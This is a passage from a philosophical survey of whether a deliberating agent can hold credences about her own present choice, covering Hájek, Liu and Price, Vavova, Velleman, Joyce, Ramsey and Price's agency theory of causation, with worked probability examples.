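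Marple's gap has most of the features that Hájek objected to. Her credence lapses and later returns, and neither change happens by conditionalization. If she thinks that a guilty butler would probably kill again, her credence in another murder lapses too. She is uncertain all afternoon without having a definite credence. And if she had known in the morning that she would spend the afternoon thinking, Reflection, applied literally, would have left her without a credence that morning too. One could restrict Reflection to times when the person has a credence, but that would also solve the problem for the deliberating diner.

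So any theory that describes real people must allow some gaps, and Hájek cannot reject the strong thesis merely because it leads to them. But the comparison does not show that the diner must have a gap. Marple could keep the 75% figure in mind but treat it as out of date, and Liu and Price accept that whether to call this a credence is partly a matter of terminology. They also say that faster thinking could in principle remove gaps of this kind.

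Marple's credence lapses because she has found new evidence, while the diner's is supposed to lapse merely because she has begun to choose. The case of discovering that one is the agent raises a similar difficulty. Liu and Price compare it to Marple realizing that the butler is a man she once saw trying on a bowler in a hat shop. She had hardly suspected that man, and now she suspends her opinion of him along with her opinion of the butler. But she has learned something new about the man, whereas Hájek's agent had already taken everything she knew about herself into account. Liu and Price acknowledge both disanalogies and turn to a separate argument, about how people know their own minds, to deal with them.

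The analogy also doesn't help with known chances. If a source Marple trusted completely told her that the butler was 60% likely to be guilty, she could adopt that figure and stop pacing. By the same reasoning, a diner who learned the chance that she would choose red could adopt it as her credence, though she would still have to choose a wine.

### Resolutions that are hard to keep

Vavova agrees with Hájek that gaps cause problems and that many of the arguments for the strong thesis fail. But she thinks he overlooks the best version of the idea, which she takes from the philosopher Berislav Marušić, because he discusses easy choices, such as those about wine. She considers someone who is thinking of running a marathon and has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will keep up the training, she believes against her evidence. If she believes she probably won't,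 it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to do it. She seems to have to be irrational or insincere, or else never commit to anything difficult.

Vavova compares this with a second runner, who never breaks a resolution but has only a 30% chance of winning a place through a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both runners. But the first runner would be mistaken to think of her own chances the way the second does, because she would be treating something that is up to her as if it were not, and she might bring about her own failure.

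Vavova does not conclude that the first runner should have no credence. A smoker who wants to quit needs to know how often people fail, so that she can arrange support and avoid starting at a stressful time. Vavova thinks that deliberation "complicates" prediction, and that a credence about one's own success is relevant in a different way to someone who is deciding. She sketches two ways to work this out. The runner might be more confident of success than the 30% chance warrants, which violates the Principal Principle, or she might treat her record as weaker evidence than the lottery odds and hold the 30% estimate less firmly.

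By Vavova's account, the problem arises only to the extent that an act is hard to do, so it barely affects the choice of wine. The strong thesis also would not solve it. The runner mostly doubts whether she will get up and train on mornings months from now, and Spohn and Levi both came to allow credences about later choices. She could give up every credence about what she will decide today and still expect to drop out of training. Vavova is closer to Hájek than to Levi on whether a deliberating agent may have option-credences, but she disagrees with Hájek about what role such credences should play once a person has them. Neither of Vavova's sketches settles how far the runner may depart from her record.

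## The case that intentions are beliefs that make themselves true: Velleman and Joyce

When Vavova's runner decides what to believe about her training, given her poor record, her belief may affect how the training goes, since a runner who expects to give up is more likely to do so. David Velleman and James Joyce think that ordinary decisions involve beliefs that make themselves true. On their view, when the diner decides to have red, she forms such a belief about what she will do, or about what she is deciding. If they are right, deliberation does not crowd out prediction, because making a decision is one way of making a prediction.

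### Anscombe on knowing what one is doing

Both drew on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held in *Intention* (1957) that people know what they are doing intentionally without observing themselves. The diner's friend has to listen to find out that she is ordering red, but the diner does not. Anscombe described a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. An intention is like the list, and an ordinary belief is like the detective's record. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record.

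In another of her examples, a doctor tells a patient, in front of the nurse, that the nurse will take her to the operating theatre. The doctor is both informing the patient and giving the nurse an order, and has not inferred what the nurse will do from the nurse's habits.

### Velleman's epistemic freedom

Velleman went further and held that an intention is a belief. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates this view with the example of Tamsin, who is somewhat inclined both to go to bed and to stay up reading. Velleman supposes that people have a standing desire, perhaps an unconscious one, to know what they are doing as they begin to do it. Tamsin can satisfy this desire by doing what she expects to do. If she comes to believe that she will go to bed, she therefore has an extra motive to go, which may be enough to make her do so. The same holds for believing that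 she will stay up. Either belief would make itself true, and when she forms one of them, knowing that it works this way, she has decided.

In 1989 Velleman called this position "epistemic freedom". Tamsin can "affirm any one of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong". He thought she would have this freedom even if her evidence proved what she was going to do. He adapted Anscombe's example of a doctor who tells a nurse what the nurse will do. Suppose the doctor has conclusive evidence that the nurse will take the patient to the operating theatre. Part of his evidence is that the nurse will take the patient wherever he says. If he said "the ward" instead, he would be right about that too. Velleman concluded that the evidence does not oblige the doctor to predict the outcome it proves.

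Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that the future can be open in two ways. It is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature do not settle what will happen, and epistemically open if they do not settle how someone must describe it to be right. Velleman thinks people deciding what to do face an epistemically open future and mistake it for a causally open one.

Some evidence does limit this freedom. If Tamsin knows that she is glued to her armchair, or that she hardly wants to go to bed, she cannot count on a belief that she will go to bed to make itself true. Velleman also accepted that people cannot decide on acts they are already very strongly motivated to do, an awkward consequence of his view that Fernandes points out. If someone would order red whatever she expected to do, her belief about what she will order does not affect what she orders.

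### Joyce's model of deciding

Joyce (2002), in *Levi on causal decision theory*, applied the idea of a self-fulfilling belief to decisions instead of acts. Write R for "I order red" and dR for "I decide on red". He argued that the diner cannot see herself as entirely free in the matter unless she believes that her decision will cause the act. He called this condition Efficacy, and it implies that

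P(R | dR) = 1 and P(not-R | d(not-R)) = 1.

If she is sure that she will make one decision or the other, it follows that

P(R) = 1 × P(dR) + 0 × P(d(not-R)) = P(dR).

A diner who is 0.7 confident that she will decide on red must be 0.7 confident that she will order it, because all her evidence about the order comes from evidence about her decision.

Velleman thinks the belief causes the act, whereas Joyce thinks the decision consists in the belief "I decide on red" and then causes the act. Fernandes compares Joyce's view with promising, where saying "I hereby promise" is enough to make a promise. Joyce therefore doesn't need Velleman's standing desire to explain why the belief comes true.

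In passages that Liu and Price quote, Joyce describes how the belief develops. While the two wines seem equally good, the diner is equally confident of deciding on either. As she comes to see red as better, she grows more confident that she will decide on red, and when she is certain, she has made her decision. Joyce grants that this would be wishful thinking if the beliefs were not self-fulfilling. Because they are, he says, any increase in her confidence also gives her more evidence, so her confidence never exceeds what her evidence supports.

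His 2009 talk included a more exact version, which Joyce took from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. At each step, the diner works out the average value of her options, weighted by her current credences in them. She then multiplies her credence in each option by that option's value and divides by the average:

new P(R) = P(R) × U(R) / average.

If red is worth 8.4 to a diner and white is worth 5, and her credence that she will choose red starts at 0.5, the average value is 6.7. The rule then raises her credence in red to 0.5 × 8.4 / 6.7 = 0.63. The next two steps take it to 0.74 and 0.83, and after ten steps it is above 0.99. If the wines were equally good, the rule would leave her credences unchanged, even at 0.7 and 0.3. Joyce says she would then be merely picking, and could rationally take either wine even if she leaned towards one.

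Joyce offers this model in answer to Spohn's complaint that credences about one's own acts have no use. He agrees that they play no part in justifying a choice, and he too calls them "a kind of epiphenomena". But he thinks decision theory still needs them, because beliefs about decisions help to cause actions, and Efficacy ties beliefs about acts to beliefs about decisions. How well this answers Spohn depends on the purpose of decision theory. Spohn thinks the theory should not try to describe deliberation, so he could accept Joyce's account of it and still leave the credences out of his models.

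### Ignoring evidence about one's own choice

In 2007 Joyce drew a general conclusion, the "evidential autonomy thesis", which Liu and Price quote. It holds that people who see themselves as free need not match their beliefs about an act they are considering to their prior evidence about it. If the diner has ordered white on nine of her last ten visits, she need not be 90% confident of ordering white tonight. Joyce restricted the thesis to acts that the agent is deciding on now and sees as depending only on that decision. It therefore does not cover Vavova's runner, whose training depends on many decisions she has yet to make.

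Self-fulfilment alone does not explain why anyone may ignore evidence. Liu and Price imagine a coin with "The result is heads" written on one face and "The result is tails" on the other. The sentence that lands face up is always true, but someone who knows that the coin is biased should still take the bias into account before the toss. If deciding is different, an agent must be allowed to ignore evidence while she is still choosing, and Joyce's wording leaves it unclear whether this applies from the moment she begins.

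Joyce did not think that a credence about an act could be a reason to perform it. He said that reasoning of the form "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always fallacious. Like Spohn, he thought that the diner's credence that she will order red has no bearing on how good it would be to order it. In the rule from his talk, her credences affect the average and how fast she makes up her mind, but not the value of either wine.

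Liu and Price ask what is absurd about ordering red to confirm one's own prediction, which seems at worst a rather "self-satisfied" reason. But the example doesn't show that being likely to order red is a reason to order it. If the diner enjoys being right, predicting red makes her value it more, because she wants her prediction to come true. Someone who didn't care about being right would have no such reason, however likely she was to order red. Liu and Price make a similar point when they distinguish a past prediction from the memory of having made it.

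Velleman's theory comes closer to the reasoning Joyce rejects, because Tamsin's expectation that she will go to bed gives her a motive to go. The two views are compatible if the expectation only helps to cause her act. But if her desire to know what she is doing is among the desires she should weigh, then expecting to perform an act makes it slightly better by her own standards.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

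A partly self-fulfilling belief can be treated mathematically as a forecast that affects its own accuracy. Suppose that if the diner has confidence x that she will order red, the probability that she orders it is f(x). Her forecast is correct when

f(x) = x,

and a value of x that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point. Take f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. Setting this equal to x and rearranging gives

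x(2x − 1)(x − 1) = 0,

so the correct forecasts are 0, 1/2 and 1.

The fixed point at 1/2 is unstable. If she starts with a forecast of 0.6, her probability of ordering red is 0.648, and if she revises her forecast to 0.648, the probability becomes 0.716. Further revisions take her forecast to 0.803, 0.899 and 0.972, and on towards 1. If she starts at 0.4, the same process takes it towards 0. This happens because each revision near a fixed point multiplies a small error by roughly the slope of the function, f′(x) = 6x(1 − x). The slope is 1.5 at 1/2, so errors there grow, while at 0 and 1 it is zero and errors shrink.

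In 1954, economists worked out when a correct forecast of this kind exists. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied public forecasts of social events, such as prices. They showed that if a forecaster could predict the outcome correctly in private, and the outcome varied continuously with the published forecast and stayed within fixed limits, then some published forecast would also be correct. Herbert Simon reached a similar result for election forecasts, which might lead some voters to join the winning side and others to support the underdog. For a single probability, let f(x) be the actual probability of the outcome when the published forecast is x. The difference f(x) − x is at least 0 when x = 0 and at most 0 when x = 1, so if f is continuous, f(x) = x for some x from 0 to 1.

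Even a defiant agent can have a correct forecast under these conditions. Suppose the more confident she is that she will order red, the less likely she is to order it, with f(x) = 1 − x. Her forecast is correct only at the fixed point, 1/2. If she starts at 0.8 and adopts each new probability as her forecast, she alternates between 0.8 and 0.2. If she instead moves halfway to the new probability, she reaches 1/2 in one step.

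*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a harder case, in which a machine has to predict what a man named Bob will do after he sees the prediction, and Bob always tries to do the opposite. If the machine can answer only "red" or "white", neither answer will be correct as long as Bob succeeds. Letting it state a probability may not help. If Bob orders red whenever the stated probability of red is 1/2 or less, and otherwise orders white, f jumps from 1 to 0 and has no fixed point. The researchers could still predict his choice in private, by working out how he would react to the answer they planned to show him. But if Bob were his own predictor, he could not keep the forecast from himself.

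A person's forecast of her own choice can make itself less likely to come true even if she isn't defiant. In an example by the philosopher Andy Egan that Joyce discusses, a would-be assassin is deciding whether to shoot a king. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and refraining is worth 0. She knows that 30% of people like her have a brain lesion that makes them miss, and that 70% of those with the lesion shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. At first, the expected value of shooting is 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4. But deciding to shoot would be evidence that she has the lesion, raising its probability to 0.75 and lowering the expected value of shooting to −5. Deciding to refrain would lower the probability to 0.125 and raise the expected value of shooting to 7.5.

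Her credences settle only when the probability of the lesion is 0.5 and both acts are worth 0. Her credence that she will shoot is then 0.6 if she has held fixed how strongly each act indicates the lesion, and 0.4 if she has held fixed how the lesion affects people's acts. Joyce leans towards the second method but says he has no principled argument against the first. On either method, she may rationally shoot or not shoot.

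### Choosing among correct forecasts

When several forecasts would be correct, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives the example of self-confidence. People who think they are competent work at improving and become more competent, while people who think they are incompetent may stop trying and get worse. The post recommends choosing the most effective fixed point.

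This means choosing by desirability, as the agent in Joyce's model also does. Under his rule, a diner who starts with a credence of only 0.05 that she will order red passes 0.99 after fifteen steps, because red is better. With f(x) = 3x² − 2x³, a diner who starts at 0.05 becomes more and more certain that she will order white, whatever the wines are worth to her. A theory of rational deciding needs a process like Joyce's, because self-confirming forecasts alone can lead someone to the worse option.

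But if desirability determines which belief the agent forms, it is less clear what epistemic freedom explains. Fernandes argues that Velleman and Joyce take for granted that the agent can form either belief. She imagines Raamy, who is so stubborn that he would swim into a crocodile-infested river if he believed he was going to. He is also so afraid of crocodiles that he cannot form the belief, and he knows this. The belief would make itself true, yet he does not feel free to swim. So a self-fulfilling belief can explain the feeling of freedom only if the person is also able to form it. But someone who can form either belief as she likes can already decide either way, so Fernandes concludes that being entitled to either belief adds nothing to the explanation of why people feel free.

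This objection is more serious for Velleman than for Joyce. Velleman wanted to explain the feeling of freedom, while Joyce, as Fernandes notes, mainly wanted to say which options are rationally available to an agent. Even so, Joyce does not explain how the diner can make up her mind.

### Is deciding a kind of wishful thinking?

The philosophers H. P. Grice, Rae Langton and Kieran Setiya have argued that a person is not justified in forming a belief merely because it would be true and justified once she had formed it. Fernandes develops the point with a variant of one of Langton's cases. Carlo gets whatever he believes he will get for Christmas, within reason, because his mother finds out what he expects and buys it. Fernandes thinks that even if Carlo discovers how this works, he is not justified in forming the belief that he will get a toy bear, because before he forms it he has no more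 evidence for a bear than for a train.

Carlo's position is much like that of Velleman's doctor, who will also be right whatever he says. If the doctor seems more reasonable, it is probably because he is giving an order, and he can have good medical reasons for an order without any evidence that he will give it. This suggests that his decision is separate from his prediction and justifies it. A defender of Velleman could reply that once Carlo understands the arrangement, believing in the bear is simply his way of choosing it, and is no more wishful than ticking a box on a form.

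Joyce's claim that the diner's evidence grows with her confidence does not fully answer the objection, because it shows that her confidence has support after each increase but does not explain what justifies the increase. His 2009 talk gives a better answer. In it, he says that until an agent finishes deliberating, her credences about her acts are just predictions, and he assumes that learning that an act is better than average increases a person's motivation to perform it. So when the diner learns that red is better, she has ordinary evidence that she will order it and can raise her credence without wishful thinking. But this makes her credences during deliberation much more like the ones Hájek defends, and gives evidential autonomy a smaller role.

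Fernandes raises a further problem about beliefs that do rest on evidence. Suppose Tamsin's partner tells her that she will go to bed, and she believes it because she trusts him. On Velleman's account, this belief can tip the balance toward going to bed and so make itself true, just as a decision would. She has as much epistemic freedom over it as over a decision, even though it came from testimony. Velleman can require that a decision come from the person's desires instead. That would distinguish decisions from other self-fulfilling beliefs, but the distinction would no longer depend on what she is entitled to believe, because a desire does not make a belief more justified.

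### Intentions without beliefs, and beliefs without intentions

Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, gave a well-known example of someone who intends to do something without believing that he will. A man intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home, but he knows that once on his bicycle he tends to ride home without thinking, so he isn't confident that he will stop. If an intention to stop were a belief that he would stop, he couldn't have the intention without the belief.

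Velleman can reply that "intention" can mean either what a person has decided on or the goal with which she acts, and that his theory is about the first. Stopping at the bookshop may then be only the cyclist's goal. This does not seem right if the cyclist has weighed the matter and made up his mind, so Velleman may have to say that the cyclist has decided only to try to remember.

Joyce's version handles the case more easily because the cyclist's belief is about his decision, so he can be certain that he has decided to stop while doubting that he will. His doubt means that Efficacy fails for stopping at the bookshop, and Joyce applies his model only to acts that an agent believes depend only on her present decision.

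Bratman also raised the opposite problem, that some beliefs about one's own conduct have the features Velleman attributes to intentions but aren't intentions. A diner who decides on red wine may also expect to stain her teeth, and her expectation comes partly from her wish to drink it. She doesn't intend to stain her teeth, so Velleman needs a further way to exclude beliefs about side effects.

Pamela Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* avoids these difficulties by separating the decision from any belief based on evidence. Hieronymi is tempted to say that answering the question of what to do is committing oneself to bringing about a change, not affirming a proposition. She would also let people rely on their own agency by default, so the diner can assume she will order what she has decided on without first having evidence that she is reliable. This can only be a default, because the runner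 and the cyclist both have good evidence that their decisions may not last.

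## The case that choosing is not a factual question: Ramsey, Price and the agency theory of causation

Frank Ramsey anticipated Hieronymi's idea that deciding means committing oneself to a change, without affirming a proposition. Ramsey thought that someone deciding whether to eat a cake faces questions of fact, such as whether it will make him ill, but that whether he will eat it is not one of them. Huw Price and Yang Liu used this idea to defend a version of the strong thesis, and Price and Peter Menzies used a related idea to explain why people have a concept of causation.

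### Something to make true

The cake example comes from Ramsey's 1929 essay, published posthumously in *Foundations of Mathematics and Other Logical Essays* (1931). A man leaves a cake alone because he believes that if he eats it he will be ill. Suppose this belief means "either I won't eat it or I'll be ill". Then it is true because he doesn't eat the cake, yet someone who thinks the cake is harmless will still say he made a mistake. Ramsey held that before the man acts, he and his critic differ in their degree of belief that he will be ill given that he eats the cake. The man's might be 0.9 and the critic's 0.1. Afterwards, when both know that he neither ate it nor fell ill, they still differ over the general rules they would apply to such cases.

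Ramsey wrote that a person can have this conditional degree of belief without any definite degree of belief that he will eat the cake, because eating it is not "an intellectual problem" for him. On this view, a man who is still deciding about the cake has nothing to estimate, which goes further than Spohn's argument that a degree of belief about one's own choice has no use. A person may have no use for an opinion about the height of a distant mountain, but the mountain still has a height that he could estimate.

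Ramsey applied this only to present choices. In a footnote that Liu and Price quote, he accepted that a person can treat "Shall I be able to keep it up?" as a question of fact, though only by "dissociating" his future self. Vavova's runner asks this kind of question about her training, so Ramsey could allow her a credence of 0.3 that she will succeed.

### Transparency

Many defenders of the strong thesis appeal to freedom or agency without saying how either would rule out a credence. Hájek parodies them with the instruction "Wave hands at 'free will'" and objects that such appeals prove too much. The diner's friend also regards her as a free agent, and nobody thinks this prevents him from being 70% confident that she will order red. A better argument would have to rely on something specific to the diner's own perspective on her present choice.

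Liu and Price find this in what the philosophers Roy Edgley and Richard Moran call transparency. If someone asks the diner whether she believes it is raining, she looks out of the window rather than examining her own mind. If the question is whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, she tries to remember, and if it is whether her friend believes it is raining, she thinks about what he has said. She answers a question about belief by checking the weather only when the question is about her own present belief.

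Edgley meant that an agent cannot separate the question of whether it is raining from the question of whether she believes it is, because in answering one she answers the other. The correct answers can still differ, since she may believe that it is raining when it isn't. That she can't separate the questions helps to explain why "I believe that it's raining, but it isn't" sounds absurd even though it could be true, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox.

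Moran distinguishes two ways a person can learn what she thinks. She can do so theoretically, by gathering evidence about her own mind as she would about anyone else's, or deliberatively, by making up her mind. He argues that nobody could rely on the theoretical way alone, because someone who treated all her thoughts as evidence about herself, and never settled what was true, would have no beliefs for the evidence to be about.

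He extends this to action. When the diner asks herself what she is about to do, she normally considers which wine would be better, and once she has decided, she knows what she will order. Liu and Price conclude that the strong thesis is, at its core, the practical case of transparency. While she deliberates, the deliberative path to knowing her choice displaces the theoretical one. On this reading, the thesis excludes credences based on evidence about herself but allows a credence she forms by partly making up her mind.

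The comparison between belief and action is not exact, because transparency concerns what a person believes now, whereas the strong thesis concerns what she will do once she has finished deliberating. The closer parallel would be predicting what one will conclude, which seems possible. If the detective Marple remembers that in eight of her last ten cases she ended up convinced that her first suspect was guilty, she can be 80% confident that she will reach that conclusion again today, even though she is still working it out.

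### Ordering toast

Liu and Price illustrate their view with a guest at a bed and breakfast. On the first morning the proprietor asks him whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast the next day. If he says yes to the first question, he has ordered toast, and she can charge him for it even if he doesn't eat it. His answer to the second is only a forecast. All week he predicts that he will order toast the next day, but he never does. Finally, she asks sarcastically whether he will have toast today, and whether he expects to order toast today.

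It is hard to see how he could answer the second part separately. Liu and Price consider three ordinary explanations: he may be unable to think about both parts at once, the second may become trivial once he has answered the first, or, while he is deciding, his expectation may change too quickly to be worth reporting.

They illustrate the first explanation with two imaginary machines that move left or right at random. One tosses an internal coin and can estimate the chance of heads while the coin is in the air. The other has no coin, so it unplugs its processor and tosses that. It can't estimate anything until the processor is plugged in again. If people were like the second machine, they would lack credences about their present choices, but only because of how they happen to be built.

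Liu and Price think transparency provides a stronger reason. They argue that for a guest deciding whether to order toast, "Do you expect to order toast today?" is the same question as whether to order it. An assistant on his phone might put the chance at 80%, but it is not part of the agent in Moran's sense, because it shares no responsibility for his decision. They compare it to a device that predicts a tennis umpire's rulings but has no authority to call a ball out, however accurate its predictions are.

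This shows that the guest can't answer the proprietor's first question by reading out "80%", but 80% may still be his opinion. If he trusts the assistant and another guest asks whether any toast is likely to be left, he could use the figure in his reply. Their argument is therefore strongest for credences that a person forms by taking responsibility for a question, but Hájek was defending other credences too.

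### Whether Joyce disagrees with Levi

Liu and Price use the same distinction to argue that the disagreement between Joyce and Levi is mostly about how to use the word "belief". Ramsey and Levi reserve the word for states that are supposed to fit the world and that change in response to evidence. An intention is instead like the shopping list in Anscombe's example, because the person is supposed to make the world fit it. On this usage, the diner first forms an intention to order red and then comes to believe that she will, with her intention as the evidence.

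Joyce counts the intention itself as partly a belief. He can do this by allowing that some beliefs need no prior evidence, or by counting the evidence that a self-fulfilling belief creates for itself. Either way, he agrees that the diner doesn't settle what to order by looking at her past orders. In 2012 Jenann Ismael, whose view is close to Joyce's, drew a similar comparison with Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein denied that people know their own intentions, because he thought it made no sense for them to doubt what they intend. Ismael says they do know them, though she calls this knowledge "degenerate because self-fulfilling".

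Both sides can also accept the stepwise model that Joyce took from Skyrms. After one step, the diner has partly formed an intention to order red, and Ramsey could allow her a credence based on that. Liu and Price hold that the strong thesis applies within each step, while she is adjusting her intention, and does not exclude credences between steps.

They also use transparency to explain Joyce's remark that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always fallacious. While the diner is deliberating, her reasons for ordering red determine her credence that she will order it, so that credence cannot be one of the reasons.

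Liu and Price's diagnosis fits much of what Joyce wrote in 2002 and 2007, but some differences remain. Joyce says that a deliberating agent "need not" match her beliefs about her act to her earlier evidence, which implies that she may. Liu and Price consider this too weak, since on Moran's account she is no longer engaged in that kind of inquiry. In his 2009 talk, Joyce also described an agent's credences about her acts as predictions until she finishes deliberating, which Levi could not have accepted merely by changing his vocabulary.

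The choice of view can also affect what a person should do, as the case of the would-be assassin shows. In Joyce's treatment, leaning towards shooting makes her more confident that she has the lesion, until shooting and refraining are equally good. But Ramsey also held that a person's present choice is, from her own point of view, irrelevant to anything in the past. If the assassin agreed with him, her credence that she has the lesion would stay at 0.3, shooting would still be worth 4, and she should shoot.

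### Probabilities from the agent's point of view

Ramsey made this claim while trying to explain why people think the present affects the future but not the past. He held that present events can plainly change people's opinions of the past. Wet streets this morning, for example, are evidence of rain last night. But he wrote that whatever a person might now choose is, for that person, "irrelevant to any past event". Other people can treat her choice as a sign of the past, and so can she later on. While she is choosing, though, it affects only her probabilities for the future, and in this sense he called a person's present action an "ultimate contingency".

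Price took that phrase for the subtitle of *The Direction of Causation* (1993), which starts from two facts that a theory of causation should explain. If A causes B, then B doesn't cause A, and effects never, or almost never, come before their causes. His explanation relies on agent probabilities, which are the probabilities a person gives to outcomes if she supposes that she performs an act and treats that act as having no prior causes. Price described free actions as "probabilistically independent of everything except their effects".

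Suppose half of a population has a certain gene. Of those with the gene, 80% smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. The gene also affects cancer. Half the people who have it get cancer, and so do 10% of those who don't, whether or not they smoke. It follows that 80% of smokers have the gene and only 20% of non-smokers do, so the observed cancer rates are

smokers: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42,

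non-smokers: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

An insurer would have good reason to charge smokers more. But someone who is deciding whether to smoke, and who treats her choice as having no prior causes, has a credence of 0.5 in having the gene whichever option she considers. Her agent probability of cancer is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30 whether or not she smokes.

Price set out the agency theory in 1991 and developed it with Menzies in 1993. It holds that A causes B when bringing about A raises the agent probability of B. In this example, smoking does not cause cancer. The table compares this example with a version in which smoking adds 0.2 to everyone's risk.

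| Probability of | Among smokers | Among non-smokers | For an agent, if she smokes | For an agent, if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having the gene | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cancer, if smoking is harmless | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cancer, if smoking adds 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

In the second version, smokers' observed risk is 0.44 higher, but only 0.20 of this comes from smoking. The gene accounts for the rest, which the agent probabilities leave out.

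The first row shows how the theory gives causation a direction. The gene is four times as common among smokers, but smoking doesn't raise its agent probability, so smoking doesn't cause it. If someone could give a person the gene, however, the probability that this person smokes would rise from 0.2 to 0.8. The gene therefore causes smoking, although the correlation between them has no direction of its own. (Decision theorists call cases in which an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause Newcomb problems.)

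### Whether the theory is circular

"Bringing about" is already a causal idea, and so is the idea of an act with no prior causes, so the theory seems to explain causation in terms of itself. Menzies and Price replied by comparing causation to colour. Some philosophers hold that an object is red if it would look red to normal observers in standard conditions. This isn't circular, because children learn what "looks red" means from examples and don't need a definition of red. Menzies and Price thought that people similarly learn what it is to bring something about by doing it.

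James Woodward, whose own theory of causation is based on manipulation, objected in 2003 that people don't get the concept of causation purely from experience. He argued that they also rely on innate mechanisms and on practical skills learned without any particular conscious experience. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (2014), Price replies that he and Menzies meant "experience" in the sense of having done something, as when a job advertisement asks for teaching experience.

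Price now tries to explain why creatures like us came to think in causal terms, instead of defining causation. Our ancestors had to be agents for this to happen, but they didn't need a concept of agency, and a theorist can describe what they did in causal language without circularity. Price concedes that the theory would be a poor account of what a world must contain for there to be causes in it, because agency is itself a kind of causation and the account would therefore presuppose what it was meant to explain.

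The revision avoids the charge of circularity, but it also reduces what the theory can justify. A smoker may know that a gene influences her choice and ask why she should treat the choice as having no prior causes. An account of how people acquired causal concepts can explain why she tends to treat it that way, but it doesn't show that she is right to do so.

Woodward also argued that free action is not enough to identify causes. Suppose an experimenter gives some patients a drug that has no effect, but 60% of them recover, compared with 40% of the others, because being given a pill makes people expect to get better. Since the experimenter gives out the pills freely and this raises the probability of recovery, the agency theory seems to imply that taking the drug causes recovery. Woodward's solution is to count only interventions. An intervention changes one thing in a way that could affect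 another only through that first thing. If the experimenter hid the drug in the patients' food, they would not expect to get better because of it, and the recovery rate would stay at 40%.

Price accepts this correction and compares it with the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's example of a man in a tie shop who learns that ties can look a different colour under unusual lighting. The man still relies on his eyes, but he learns when to correct for the lighting. Similarly, Price thinks people begin by treating their own voluntary acts as interventions and learn to recognize the exceptions. This requires other causal knowledge, such as the effects of patients' expectations, so agent probabilities alone can't identify the causes in every case.

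### Causes beyond anyone's reach

The movement of continental plates causes earthquakes, though nobody can move a plate. Menzies and Price proposed that people extend the idea of causation to such events because these events resemble ones people can control, in features that are not themselves causal. Woodward pointed out that seismologists' small models of plates can look right and still mislead, because processes that hardly matter in a small model can become important at full size. The models therefore need to resemble the plates in their causes, but Menzies and Price had hoped to explain causation without assuming it.

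Price replies that Woodward has the same problem. Woodward also believes that there are causes inside the sun, where nobody will ever intervene, so he must have some grounds for extending the concept that far, perhaps that the laws of physics are the same there. Price says the agency theory can use the same grounds, whatever they are. This is a fair answer from someone who has given up defining causation, but it doesn't rescue the original definition. In *Old Problems for the Agency Theory of Causal Discourse* (2018), Shyane Siriwardena argues that even the revised theory falls short, because rules based on agency don't cover every case in which people apply the concept of causation to particular events.

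### Whether causes depend on agents

An agency theory of causation might seem to imply that nothing caused anything before there were agents. Woodward wrote that a view on which causal connections depend on our interests or abilities would be "bizarre and magical". Menzies and Price again compared causation with colour. Sunsets were red before any animal could see them, because people describe the distant past using their present colour concepts. People can likewise say that earthquakes had causes long before there were agents.

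Price has since concluded that causation depends on the agent's perspective more than he and Menzies had thought. He imagines creatures in a part of the universe where the processes that give time its apparent direction run the opposite way. They would take our future to be their past and would think that causes run in the opposite direction. Price holds that neither they nor we would be wrong. He compares causation to being a foreigner. People on each side of a border correctly call those on the other side foreigners. Foreigners are real, but who counts as one depends on who is speaking.

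Price says that an agent's perspective depends on what she can know before she acts and what she takes to be under her control. Ordinary disagreements about causes can have the same source. If a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, few people would say that a stranger in a distant city caused the death by not bringing some, although doing so would have saved him. They treat the stranger's behaviour as part of the background. Woodward agrees that such judgments depend partly on what speakers consider a serious possibility.

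The comparison with foreigners also shows that only some things depend on perspective. Two people on opposite sides of a border can agree about where everyone lives. Similarly, Price's reversed creatures could agree with us about how often the gene, smoking and cancer occur together, but they would disagree with us about which a person could use to bring about the others.

### What choosers know about themselves

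Hájek points out that a person making a choice usually has better evidence about it than anyone watching, because she can also introspect. He adds that she makes the choice and learns of it before anyone else. It would be strange if her friend could have a credence about what she will choose and she, who knows more, could not.

Liu and Price reply that the diner's extra knowledge comes from deliberating, and that deliberating prevents her from treating herself as an object of study. Similarly, Marple's opinion is unsettled, unlike the constable's, because she has seen evidence that he hasn't. The reply accounts for what the diner learns by making up her mind, but it is less convincing about evidence she shares with her friend, such as the fact that she ordered white on nine of her last ten visits.

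In calculating her agent probabilities, an agent leaves out only the evidence that her choice would provide, and she can still use whatever else she knows about herself. If family history raises the credence of someone deciding whether to smoke that she has the gene to 0.9, her agent probability of cancer becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46, whether or not she smokes.

Leaving this out also helps the strong thesis with its credence gaps. Suppose the smoker has a credence of 0.5 in having the gene, which would be 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. By the same arithmetic as in the case of Hájek's holiday, her credence that she will smoke must be

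(0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5.

If she instead gives the gene a credence of 0.5 whether or not she smokes, the calculation becomes 0 / 0, and nothing follows about whether she will smoke. Someone who accepts Ramsey's claim can therefore keep her credences about the past. She has to go without credences only about her options and whatever she thinks her choice will affect. If she extends the claim to everything her choice doesn't affect, as Price does, she can also keep her credences about events elsewhere. Hájek could then have a credence about what his twin will choose, but he would have to treat his own choice as no evidence about his twin's, however alike the two have always been.

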